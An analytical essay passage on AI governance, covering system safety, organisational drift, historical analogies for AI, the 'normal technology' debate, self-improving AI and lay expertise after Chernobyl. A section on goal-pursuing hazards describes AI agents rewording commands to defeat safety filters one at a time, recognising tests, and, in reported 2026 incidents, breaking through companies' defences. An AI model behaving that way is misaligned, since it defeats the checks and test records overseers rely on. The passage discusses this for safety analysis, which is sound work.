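In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the software failed. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. People are bad at watching a machine that usually works, so the driver was a weak safeguard. The safety researcher Carl Macrae, whose study Ansell describes in *The AI Two-Step*, also found gaps in Uber's safety expertise and supervision. The ward doctor who signs hundreds of accurate letters and then misses a bad one could be blamed in the same way.

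Dobbe applies system safety to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which defined an AI system's safety as avoiding harmful outputs. He objects that this describes how reliable a model is, not whether people are safe when they use it. He also thinks model developers suffer from what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limits like those steel places on a bridge builder, so companies keep adding functions and patches until nobody fully understands the result. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that hospitals and other safety-critical users may do better with simpler models or none.

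Dobbe's main point is sound, since nobody can tell from the chatbot alone whether the hospital's letters are safe. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that developers cannot predict every use, and that long conversations can make a chatbot's safety training less effective. But some properties of a model matter almost everywhere. For example, a model that gives correct instructions for making a dangerous pathogen is a hazard in any system open to the public. A STAMP analysis is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because it starts from a particular use and the losses that people want to prevent, and the chatbot has an enormous number of uses. Dobbe takes this as an argument against general-purpose AI, but a developer could as easily take it as a limit of the method, in which case hospitals, banks and schools would have to do the analysis themselves for each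 use.

### What a list of disasters cannot show

Barkett and colleagues chose cases with unusually thorough records, which organisations produce after a disaster. They acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. To learn that, researchers would also need to study organisations that drifted and came to no harm. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they studied only the flights with damaged O-rings.

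Evidence from organisations that haven't had disasters weakens the prediction. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, namely oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the mechanisms are common wherever organisations manage risk under competitive pressure. But most airlines and nuclear plants don't have a disaster in any given year. If nearly every organisation drifts, an observer who finds drift at an AI company learns little about whether that company will have an accident. Similarly, Boeing and the FAA had worked closely together for decades, mostly with good results, before the two crashes. Drift might still be worth stopping even if only one case in 100 ended badly, provided the harm was large enough.

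NASA began with a clear standard, that gas should not reach the rings, so an observer can measure how far the agency moved from it. AI has few settled standards, which makes deviation by AI companies harder to measure. A company's published safety policy is a possible substitute, and Barkett and colleagues suggest tracking how these policies change. If a company loosens its policy after a rival's release, that would suggest normalisation, while changes that follow new safety findings would suggest learning. This is a sensible test, but a rival's release can also contain safety information, so the two explanations will sometimes predict the same change.

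### Hazards that pursue goals

Accident theories mostly deal with failures that nobody intends, such as a cold O-ring that fails to seal, and Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that operators acted in good faith. But an AI agent pursuing a goal may look for ways around a safeguard. Suppose two independent filters each miss one harmful command in 1,000. A command chosen at random would get past both about one time in a million. An agent that can reword its command and work on one filter at a time would need about 2,000 attempts on average. Designers of locks and computer security have always had to plan for an opponent who keeps trying, so AI developers may need to borrow from them as well as from accident researchers.

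Learning from near misses also becomes harder if the agent can recognise a test. Staff of a high-reliability organisation could then study every irregularity they saw and still have a misleading record.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI itself as the disaster, and questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions distract from how harm arises in real systems, and that people often treat AI as more novel than it is. Their position is strongest against stories in which a machine becomes dangerous by itself, because somebody has to give an agent its passwords, connect it to other computers and decide who may switch it off.

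But a system's behaviour depends partly on what its components can do. To explain Challenger, the Commission had to know how rubber behaves in the cold. Analysing a system that contains an AI agent likewise requires asking what goals the agent pursues and how it responds to being blocked. In Ansell's "two-step", the analyst looks first at how the technology itself can fail and then at the organisation around it. A complete account of the break-ins of summer 2026 would have to include both the configuration error and the models' conduct.

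Setting aside hypothetical inventions also fits badly with system safety, whose practitioners try to find hazards before anyone is hurt. Kroll and colleagues themselves list limited imagination about what could go wrong as a cause of disasters. A STAMP analyst can study a chemical plant before it is built, and could in principle study a more capable AI agent before it exists by asking who could stop it, what they would see and how quickly they could act. If the agent would act faster than anyone could respond, that is both a hazard in the system and a risk from AI.

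## What the history of technology can predict

A future AI agent has no accident record, so people who ask who could stop one usually compare it with an older technology whose effects they know. Their answer depends heavily on which technology they choose.

### Choosing a comparison

A historical analogy, like a test, depends on a judgement that two cases are similar in the ways that matter. Missile engineers had to assume that a flight over the Pacific was enough like one over the Arctic, and someone who compares AI with the car has to assume that the two are alike in whatever caused the outcome. American roads became safer partly because crashes were frequent and each killed only a few people, so officials could try a remedy and see whether deaths fell. Scams that use AI are also frequent and individually small, so road safety is a fair guide to controlling them, though a poor guide to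 a catastrophe that might happen only once.

Electricity, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution are common comparisons for AI, and each suggests a different policy.

| Comparison | Similarity | Policy it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Countless uses, most of them harmless | Make it widely available and set safety standards for each use | A power station does not pursue goals |
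| Nuclear weapons | Possible mass death, and few organisations able to build the most advanced systems | Track the key materials, inspect sites and negotiate treaties | A published model can be copied at almost no cost, and ordinary people use AI every day |
| Industrial revolution | Machines take over work, and their owners gain wealth and power | Protect workers, tax the gains and pay for schooling | The change took generations, and AI may not |

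The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make, so inspectors could try to track them, but they could never collect every copy of a model that anyone can download. The industrial comparison is useful partly because it suggests that AI's economic effects may be delayed. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. People also had to investigate the social costs of industrialization. In his newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls the Victorian journalist Henry Mayhew, who calculated how many Londoners lived by gathering rags, bones and cigar ends from the streets. This comparison suggests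 that governments should now be counting who loses work to AI, even before they know what to do about it.

Lawyers also have to choose what to compare AI to. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call it an "analogy trap" when policymakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure and end up with contradictory rules. If a chatbot is a product, its maker should be liable for its defects. If it is a platform, like a website that hosts other people's posts, the company may avoid much of that liability. If it is infrastructure, like a water main, the company may have to serve everyone, which is hard to combine with a duty to turn away dangerous customers.

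Electricity alone offers more than one precedent for AI. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour until everyone had one, and then its effect on growth faded. The dynamo, which generates electric current, led to a long series of further inventions, while the microscope made research more productive. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent for AI, but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the boom that computers brought in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early.

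Analysts can reduce the risk of picking a favourite historical comparison by choosing a separate one for each question and explaining each choice. The history of electricity may be a good guide to how quickly hospitals will reorganise their work around AI, but not to whether an AI agent will resist being switched off.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A government that can't tell which comparison is right may prefer to wait for evidence. David Collingridge described the problem with waiting, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

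Leaded petrol is a good example. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers who made the additive at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers, none of whom had been exposed to the fuel for long. In 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but it urged further study in case longer exposure proved harmful. Sales resumed.

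By the 1970s there was strong evidence that lead from exhausts was building up in people's blood and could damage children's brains. But oil companies had designed their refineries around leaded petrol, carmakers had designed engines for it, and drivers owned millions of those cars. The United States took until 1996 to end sales for road vehicles, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Late action was still worthwhile, because the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as sales of leaded petrol fell.

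Early ignorance about leaded fuel was partly a result of who did the research, though the dilemma makes such ignorance look unavoidable. People knew that lead was poisonous, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the fuel would slowly poison the public, but nobody had measured what small doses did over many years. For decades, scientists paid by the lead and car industries did most of the research on that question.

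One response is to assess a technology's likely effects before it spreads. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to do this from 1972 to 1995. AI is hard to assess this way because it changes while the assessors are writing. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to update their international assessment early. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent since January. Early assessment can still identify what to watch. The 1926 committee was right that longer exposure might matter, but no independent body had the job of finding out.

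Collingridge preferred to keep decisions reversible, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. If something goes wrong, a company can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters could keep some doctors in practice at writing them, and avoid a ten-year contract that ties it to one supplier. In June 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the whole industry, calling for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. Options like these cost money, and a rival who does without them may get ahead. They are also worth much more if AI takes decades to spread than if it takes a few years.

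### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is meant as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will decide its own future. The argument has five premises:

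1. AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Several stages separate the laboratory from widespread use. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns them into products. People then adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make good use of them.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the limits on the later stages come mostly from people and institutions.
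4. Earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses throughout the economy, took decades to pass through these stages.
5. Better models will not remove the limits, because most of them lie outside the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform society over decades and that people will have many chances to steer it. They therefore want governments to focus on how people use AI and on resilience (the ability to absorb shocks and recover) rather than on restricting who may develop it.

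A review on the law site Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal research. Creating the next version of an LLM is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A firm might buy the tool in a day but take years to change how it trains junior lawyers, bills clients and checks work. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising.

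### Why factories were slow to use electric motors

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David (1990). Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations within a few years. Yet in 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

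A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine in the building through shafts and belts. As an article on History News Network explains, owners therefore stacked their factories on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The first owners to buy electric motors often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts, so they gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then put everything on one floor in the order of the work and switch off the machines they weren't using, but this required a new building. According to David, whose explanation appears in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, the delay occurred because replacing a steam-era plant that still worked wasn't profitable.

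The gains were large when they came. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that the output of American factories relative to the labour and capital they used grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Compounded, that is a rise of more than 60 per cent in one decade, after less than 35 per cent over the previous three.

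The hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot is at the same stage as the factory owner who switched to electric power but kept the belts. The ward rounds, the pharmacist's check and the doctor's signature are unchanged, and only the typing is faster. Even with a better model, the hospital would have to redesign how it discharges patients to gain more.

David's study supports the fourth premise, but in his case expensive buildings that still worked caused the delay. Companies can replace software without replacing buildings. Habits, professional rules and legal responsibility are more likely to slow AI's diffusion, and we can learn less from the motor about how fast those change. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognise this difference. They distinguish deployment from diffusion, and accept that companies can now offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once. But they add that,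 almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on a given day.

The premise that harm comes only with use is the weakest. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while developers were still testing their AI agents, and some of the models had not been released. Hostile users may also adopt AI much faster than honest ones. A bank has to satisfy its lawyers, regulator and staff before it uses an AI agent, but a thief using one to rob the bank does not. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The history of electric motors supports the economic argument far more than the safety argument.

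### AI as a social and cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which people use to share and organise what other people know. They think electricity is the wrong comparison.

Their account depends on the idea that complex information can be compressed into simple summaries. A market price summarizes many facts about production costs and demand, so a buyer can act on it without knowing those facts. Election results similarly summarize opinions, and government statistics summarize people's circumstances. Leaving out detail makes these summaries useful, but it can also do damage. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that watched a few key figures before 2008 and paid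 little attention to the housing market, where problems were building.

On this view, an LLM compresses a vast body of text into something people can consult and rearrange. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers. Because the model is most accurate on what is common in its training text, it may do worst for people in rare situations and may make everyone's letters more alike.

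The comparison also raises questions about money and power that a comparison with electricity would not. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit from paying writers little. AI companies have the same relationship with everyone whose text they train on, and far fewer companies own the means of distribution than in publishing. Farrell and colleagues add that societies eventually tempered earlier social technologies with new institutions, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. These institutions appeared because people campaigned for them.

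Farrell and Shalizi apply the idea to government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. A bureaucracy sorts people into categories so that officials can deal with millions of them. Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to study where AI's categories strengthen, change or replace the older ones. They place AI in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that is two centuries old, and regard stories about superintelligence as leftovers from 1990s science fiction.

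The 2025 article made a stronger claim, that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. That claim has held up poorly, because developers now routinely build agents on LLMs, and some of these agents have broken through other companies' defences in pursuit of a goal. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like agents, but expected those systems not to be LLMs. Their account of AI's effects doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a chatbot can make job applications more alike whether or not its model can also act as an agent.

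### AI that does AI research

The main argument against relying on any of these precedents is that no earlier technology could improve itself. Electric motors, for example, did not design better motors. If AI systems can do AI research, a better system speeds up the research that produces the next one, and progress could accelerate until human institutions can't keep up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

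The argument also applies to diffusion. An AI company that automates its own research is its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a law firm to change anything. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's programming tool said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The argument could be extended to new firms staffed by AI agents, which would have no employees to retrain.

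The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replies that many inventions of the past 150 years, from electricity to the computer, also automated parts of research by providing better instruments and tools. Living standards rose steadily over that period, without any explosion in growth. He argues that AI would be different only if it could automate nearly all of research.

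When AI does nearly all of the work of AI research, small changes in the share left to people have a large effect on its speed. If AI does a share s of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the research takes 1 − s of the time it used to, so it goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. It goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. The speed therefore depends on the tasks that AI is worst at. If people still have to choose which problems are worth studying, or if experiments have to wait for scarce chips, those steps limit the speed however quickly AI writes code.

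Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. But in a footnote to their guide, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Both arguments against the events of 2026

Pew Research Center found that chatbot use among American adults rose from 33 to 49 per cent in two years, or about eight percentage points a year. Electric motors took two decades to go from under 5 to 50 per cent of factory power, a little over two points a year. By this measure, chatbot adoption has been much faster than the precedent suggests.

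But the two figures measure different things. The motor figure is a share of all the power that factories used, while a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts as a user. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, cites a closer equivalent to the motor figure. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are from well before the agents of 2026, so they can't establish how much work AI assists now. Pew's numbers show that people try AI quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied, but they don't show whether organisations are rebuilding their work around it.

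Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which shows how far AI's abilities have come, because the problem had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Claude built on two centuries of human mathematics, but it is hard to describe the proof as rearranging what other people already knew.

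The proof is weaker evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, since that view concerns the gap between what AI can do and its effects, and proving a theorem doesn't by itself change how factories or hospitals work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. That is consistent, but it means that breakthroughs can't test the thesis. Testing it requires evidence about how fast organisations change and whether AI can speed up its own development.

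Mathematics also differs from most research because a computer can check every line of a proof. Parts of AI research are similar, because a developer can immediately measure whether a change makes a program faster. But researchers have no such check when they decide which question to study or whether a surprising result means anything.

Forecasts changed sharply more than once in 2026. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. Observer reports that in February 2026 the group estimated progress at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and pushed the likely arrival of human-level AI out to between 2029 and 2032. In November it moved its dates much earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, now expects the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, according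 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Two reversals in nine months reflect how uncertain the forecasters are. The best evidence about AI itself comes from the study that influenced the change. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report. By the arithmetic above, a company would see a doubling if AI did half of the work, or if it helped equally with everything. Neither is a runaway process yet. If the speedup rises to three times and then to five as the models improve, AI development will have broken the pattern of earlier technologies where that pattern matters most.

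Other evidence from inside the companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied. His analysis includes little about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, so Naam and METR could both be right about different companies.

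### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan revised the position on 10 November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They want institutions such as professions and regulators to survive but also to reform, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

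They chart these views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks on its effects. Many heads of AI companies are high on the first and low on the second, as are some of the industry's fiercest critics. Defenders of existing arrangements are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both. For example, an enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a defender may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would accept the reply and ask how to make trials faster.

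The largest change concerns self-improvement, which the original essay barely discussed. The first item on the new organisation's research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials regularly with newer models, so there will be results that could count against their view, which there were not in 2025. If reviewers start to accept the papers, the remaining human share of AI research will have shrunk, and the case for slow change will depend entirely on what happens outside the laboratories.

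### How forecasts affect what they describe

People act on forecasts like these before anyone knows whether they are right. The sociology of expectations, a branch of STS, studies how promises and warnings about a technology affect its development. Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough engineers and funders believe something will be possible, a company that doesn't pursue it seems to be falling behind. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers then planned their work to match the prediction, partly because each assumed its rivals would.

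Promises have attracted money to AI from the start. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote to pay for a summer project in 1956. She thinks they chose it to group diverse problems under one name that would appeal to their funder. Promises also attract people. Farrell complains in Programmable Mutter that social scientists are leaving universities for AI companies, which he thinks are more interested in easing the arrival of AI than in questioning it.

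Warnings also attract money, and they can lead to regulation. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft law that would give a federal centre for AI standards 100 million dollars a year and make the largest developers hire outside auditors. It has not become law, but nobody would have drafted it without the warnings. If such rules work, a warning can help prevent the disaster it describes.

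Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, suggests that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval through protests, political conflict or rivalry between states, even if the technology never arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money. He uses history to find recurring mechanisms, without assuming that AI will repeat any one case.

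The bank example also shows the limits of the idea. The customers' belief could ruin the bank because the bank depended on what they did. Managers' confidence in the O-rings on Challenger did not make them safer. AI is partly like both cases. Expectations can attract money for chips and engineers, and so affect when a system arrives, but they can't make a particular training method work or a finished model follow instructions.

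Knowing why a forecast is influential doesn't show whether it is true. Seat belt makers profit from the claim that seat belts save lives, and the claim is correct. An AI company that predicts enormously powerful systems likewise attracts investors, and its prediction could still be right. The company's interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, such as the data that Anthropic removed from METR's report, but not a reason to conclude that the prediction is false.

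Sceptics have audiences and interests too. Morris (2026), in *VET*, criticises denial and normalcy, alongside hype and doom, as common narratives about AI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may be right, but wanting an argument to be true is not evidence for or against it. Narayanan and Kapoor openly try to influence events, and describe their thesis as much as a prescription as a prediction.

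Expecting little from AI also has consequences. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a political movement that has largely declined to engage with AI and so left the debate to its opponents. A legislature that expects slow change and postpones its decisions could end up in the same position as the regulators of leaded petrol in the 1970s. A hospital that expects little from AI won't redesign its work, and the small change that results will then seem to confirm its expectation.

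Because forecasts have these effects, we can't always tell from the outcome alone who was right. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecasters may have been wrong, or people may have heeded the warning and prevented it. Forecasters can make this easier to judge by stating their assumptions in advance. The Delphi panel, for example, assumed that nobody would add new safeguards. If governments then add safeguards and the harm doesn't come, the panel's estimate remains untested.

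## Who counts as an expert

A government usually has to act before anyone can check a forecast, so it must choose whose judgement to rely on. In 1986 the British government relied on too few people for advice about radioactive sheep. The case has become a standard example in the argument over who is entitled to judge a technical question.

### Chernobyl's fallout on the Cumbrian hills

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and onto other British uplands. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. But government samples of Cumbrian lamb soon reached 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June the agriculture ministry banned farmers in the affected areas from moving or slaughtering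 sheep for three weeks. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the initial restrictions covered about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, a fifth of the national flock.

A three-week ban seemed long enough. The concentration of caesium in a lamb's body halves every 12 days as the lamb excretes it, so a lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in about a week if it ate clean grass. The scientists expected the grass to be clean because they had studied clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up through the roots and the lambs kept eating contaminated grass. On 24 July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years after the accident.

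Brian Wynne, an STS scholar, and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian farmers in the years after the ban. According to Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the official advice showed how little the scientists knew about hill farming. They told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farms have very little of that grass, and one farmer said that a full flock would turn it into "a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Another farmer, who heard an official suggest straw as feed, had never known a sheep that would eat it.

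Researchers also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would make the grazing safer. They spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment because the sheep had lost condition.

The farmers did not know the soil chemistry, though. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government, but that people who thought like physicists dominated the advice it received. The government therefore needed farmers to correct its mistakes about grazing and other scientists to correct its mistake about soil.

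### How the scientists lost the farmers' trust

Within three months the ministry had narrowed the Cumbrian restrictions from about 500 farms to 150. These lay in a crescent close to Sellafield, a coastal nuclear complex formerly called Windscale, and many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from there. Scientists said the ratio of caesium isotopes on the hills showed that it had not. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as the material ages. It was about two to one in Chernobyl's fallout and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material.

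When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the 1957 fire at a Windscale reactor, which spread caesium over much the same hills. The authorities kept a great deal about that fire secret for decades. The interviewers at first thought the farmers were avoiding the question, then realised that this was their answer. The farmers did not believe the evidence because it came from institutions that had misled them before.

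They also had reasons from their own experience. One farmer watched an official test several hundred sheep, of which 13 or 14 failed, and then retest those until only three still failed. Others asked the ministry for hilltop measurements from before 1986, and it produced none. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The scientists had therefore been wrong to rule out Sellafield, though the farmers who blamed it for everything were also wrong.

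The deficit model attributes the farmers' distrust of the scientists to a poor understanding of science. Wynne argues that the farmers judged the scientists much as anyone judges an adviser, by whether their predictions came true, whether they admitted mistakes, whether they listened to people who knew other things, and whom they worked for. He also offers a deeper explanation, that the scientists threatened the farmers' identity as specialists in their own right. This is harder to establish from interviews held after the damage, when hindsight may have sharpened the farmers' complaints. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book that takes the study as its model, gives a more conventional reading, in which local people had great difficulty understanding science.

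Nisbet's account supports Wynne on the importance of candour. In the same years, scientists from a nearby research institute won the farmers' trust. They lived in the area, spoke plainly and admitted what they didn't know. Nisbet takes much of the early history from Wynne, so the two accounts are not independent. But the evidence for the soil mistake doesn't depend on either, because the Macaulay Institute's *Radiocaesium* also reports that the early predictions were wrong for organic upland soils.

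### Two kinds of expertise

Wynne's study encouraged STS scholars to speak of "lay expertise", meaning relevant knowledge held by people without scientific qualifications, and to argue that the public should have more say in technical decisions. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, agree that official experts had too much control over these decisions. Decisions made by experts alone lack public consent, which they call the problem of legitimacy. Letting more people take part helps with this, but it leads to the problem of extension, which is how to decide how far the group of people entitled to judge a technical question should extend.

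Harry Collins and Robert Evans judge expertise by what people have learned to do, regardless of their certificates. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialist field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss the field competently without being able to do that work. Collins, who also co-wrote *The Golem at Large*, had interactional expertise in gravitational wave physics. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect the waves, and could argue with them about their detectors but could not have built one. The idea of interactional expertise came from his arguments in the 1990s with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers cannot be intelligent because they have no bodies. Collins replied that a person can come to understand a practice through talk alone, without taking part in it.

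Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" as a contradiction. The sheep farmers were a small group with contributory expertise in hill farming but no certificates, rather than typical members of the public. To separate this expertise from the farmers' interest in the outcome, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought all the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. As owners of the sheep, the financiers would have had a right to be heard about their losses, but they would still have known nothing about sheep.

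Collins and Evans overstate a little when they credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. Before 1986 hardly anyone had measured radioactivity on the high hills, and the farmers could not see it. The farmers' advice that proved right was all about grazing, feed and the behaviour of sheep.

Two groups of experts can combine what they know if just one of them learns to talk to the other. In Cumbria, the scientists should have learned enough about sheep farming to make use of the farmers' knowledge. In San Francisco, AIDS activists mastered the language of medical research and gained a say in how researchers ran drug trials.

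The same test can also reduce the number of people who count as experts. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and on television, and the flask survived. Viewers could not know that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the track beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the crash worse if left in place. Later that year American officials crashed an airliner carrying a fuel meant to reduce fires. The plane burned spectacularly, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists noticed that the crash had been more severe than planned and that some passengers could have escaped. Collins and Evans think that in both cases specialists, including those who worked for environmental and safety groups, should have interpreted the test before the public drew conclusions. They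 also think that scientists have no more claim than any other citizen to judge a technical question outside their own specialism.

### Technical and political phases

Collins and Evans divide a decision into a technical phase, which concerns what is true or would work, and a political phase, which concerns what people want.

| | Technical phase | Political phase |
|---|---|---|
| Example from Cumbria | How long will lambs stay above the limit? | How much risk should shoppers accept, and who should compensate farmers? |
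| Who takes part | People with relevant expertise, certified or not | Everyone with a stake, and citizens in general |
| How they take part | By working on the problem as it changes | By voting or answering a survey, for example |
| Whether someone can stand in for them | Only someone equally expert | Yes, such as a lawyer |
| Place of political interests | Present to some extent, but scientists should try to keep them out | Open and legitimate |

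Wynne objects that this puts the political part in the wrong place. His *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008) argues that the main dispute is over which question to ask, and only secondarily over who is qualified to answer it. When officials call a new technology a "risk issue", they assume that people are worried about risk alone, so anyone who still objects after hearing the risk figures seems ignorant. He also thinks the scientific and policy sides of a question shape each other and are never so clearly separate in practice. Sheila Jasanoff, another leading STS scholar, has made related points. Her *Technologies of Humility* puts framing, the choice of how to define a problem, first among four things that governments should examine when they manage a technology. *No funeral bells* (Jasanoff and Simmet, 2017) argues that political communities produce their knowledge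 and their values together.

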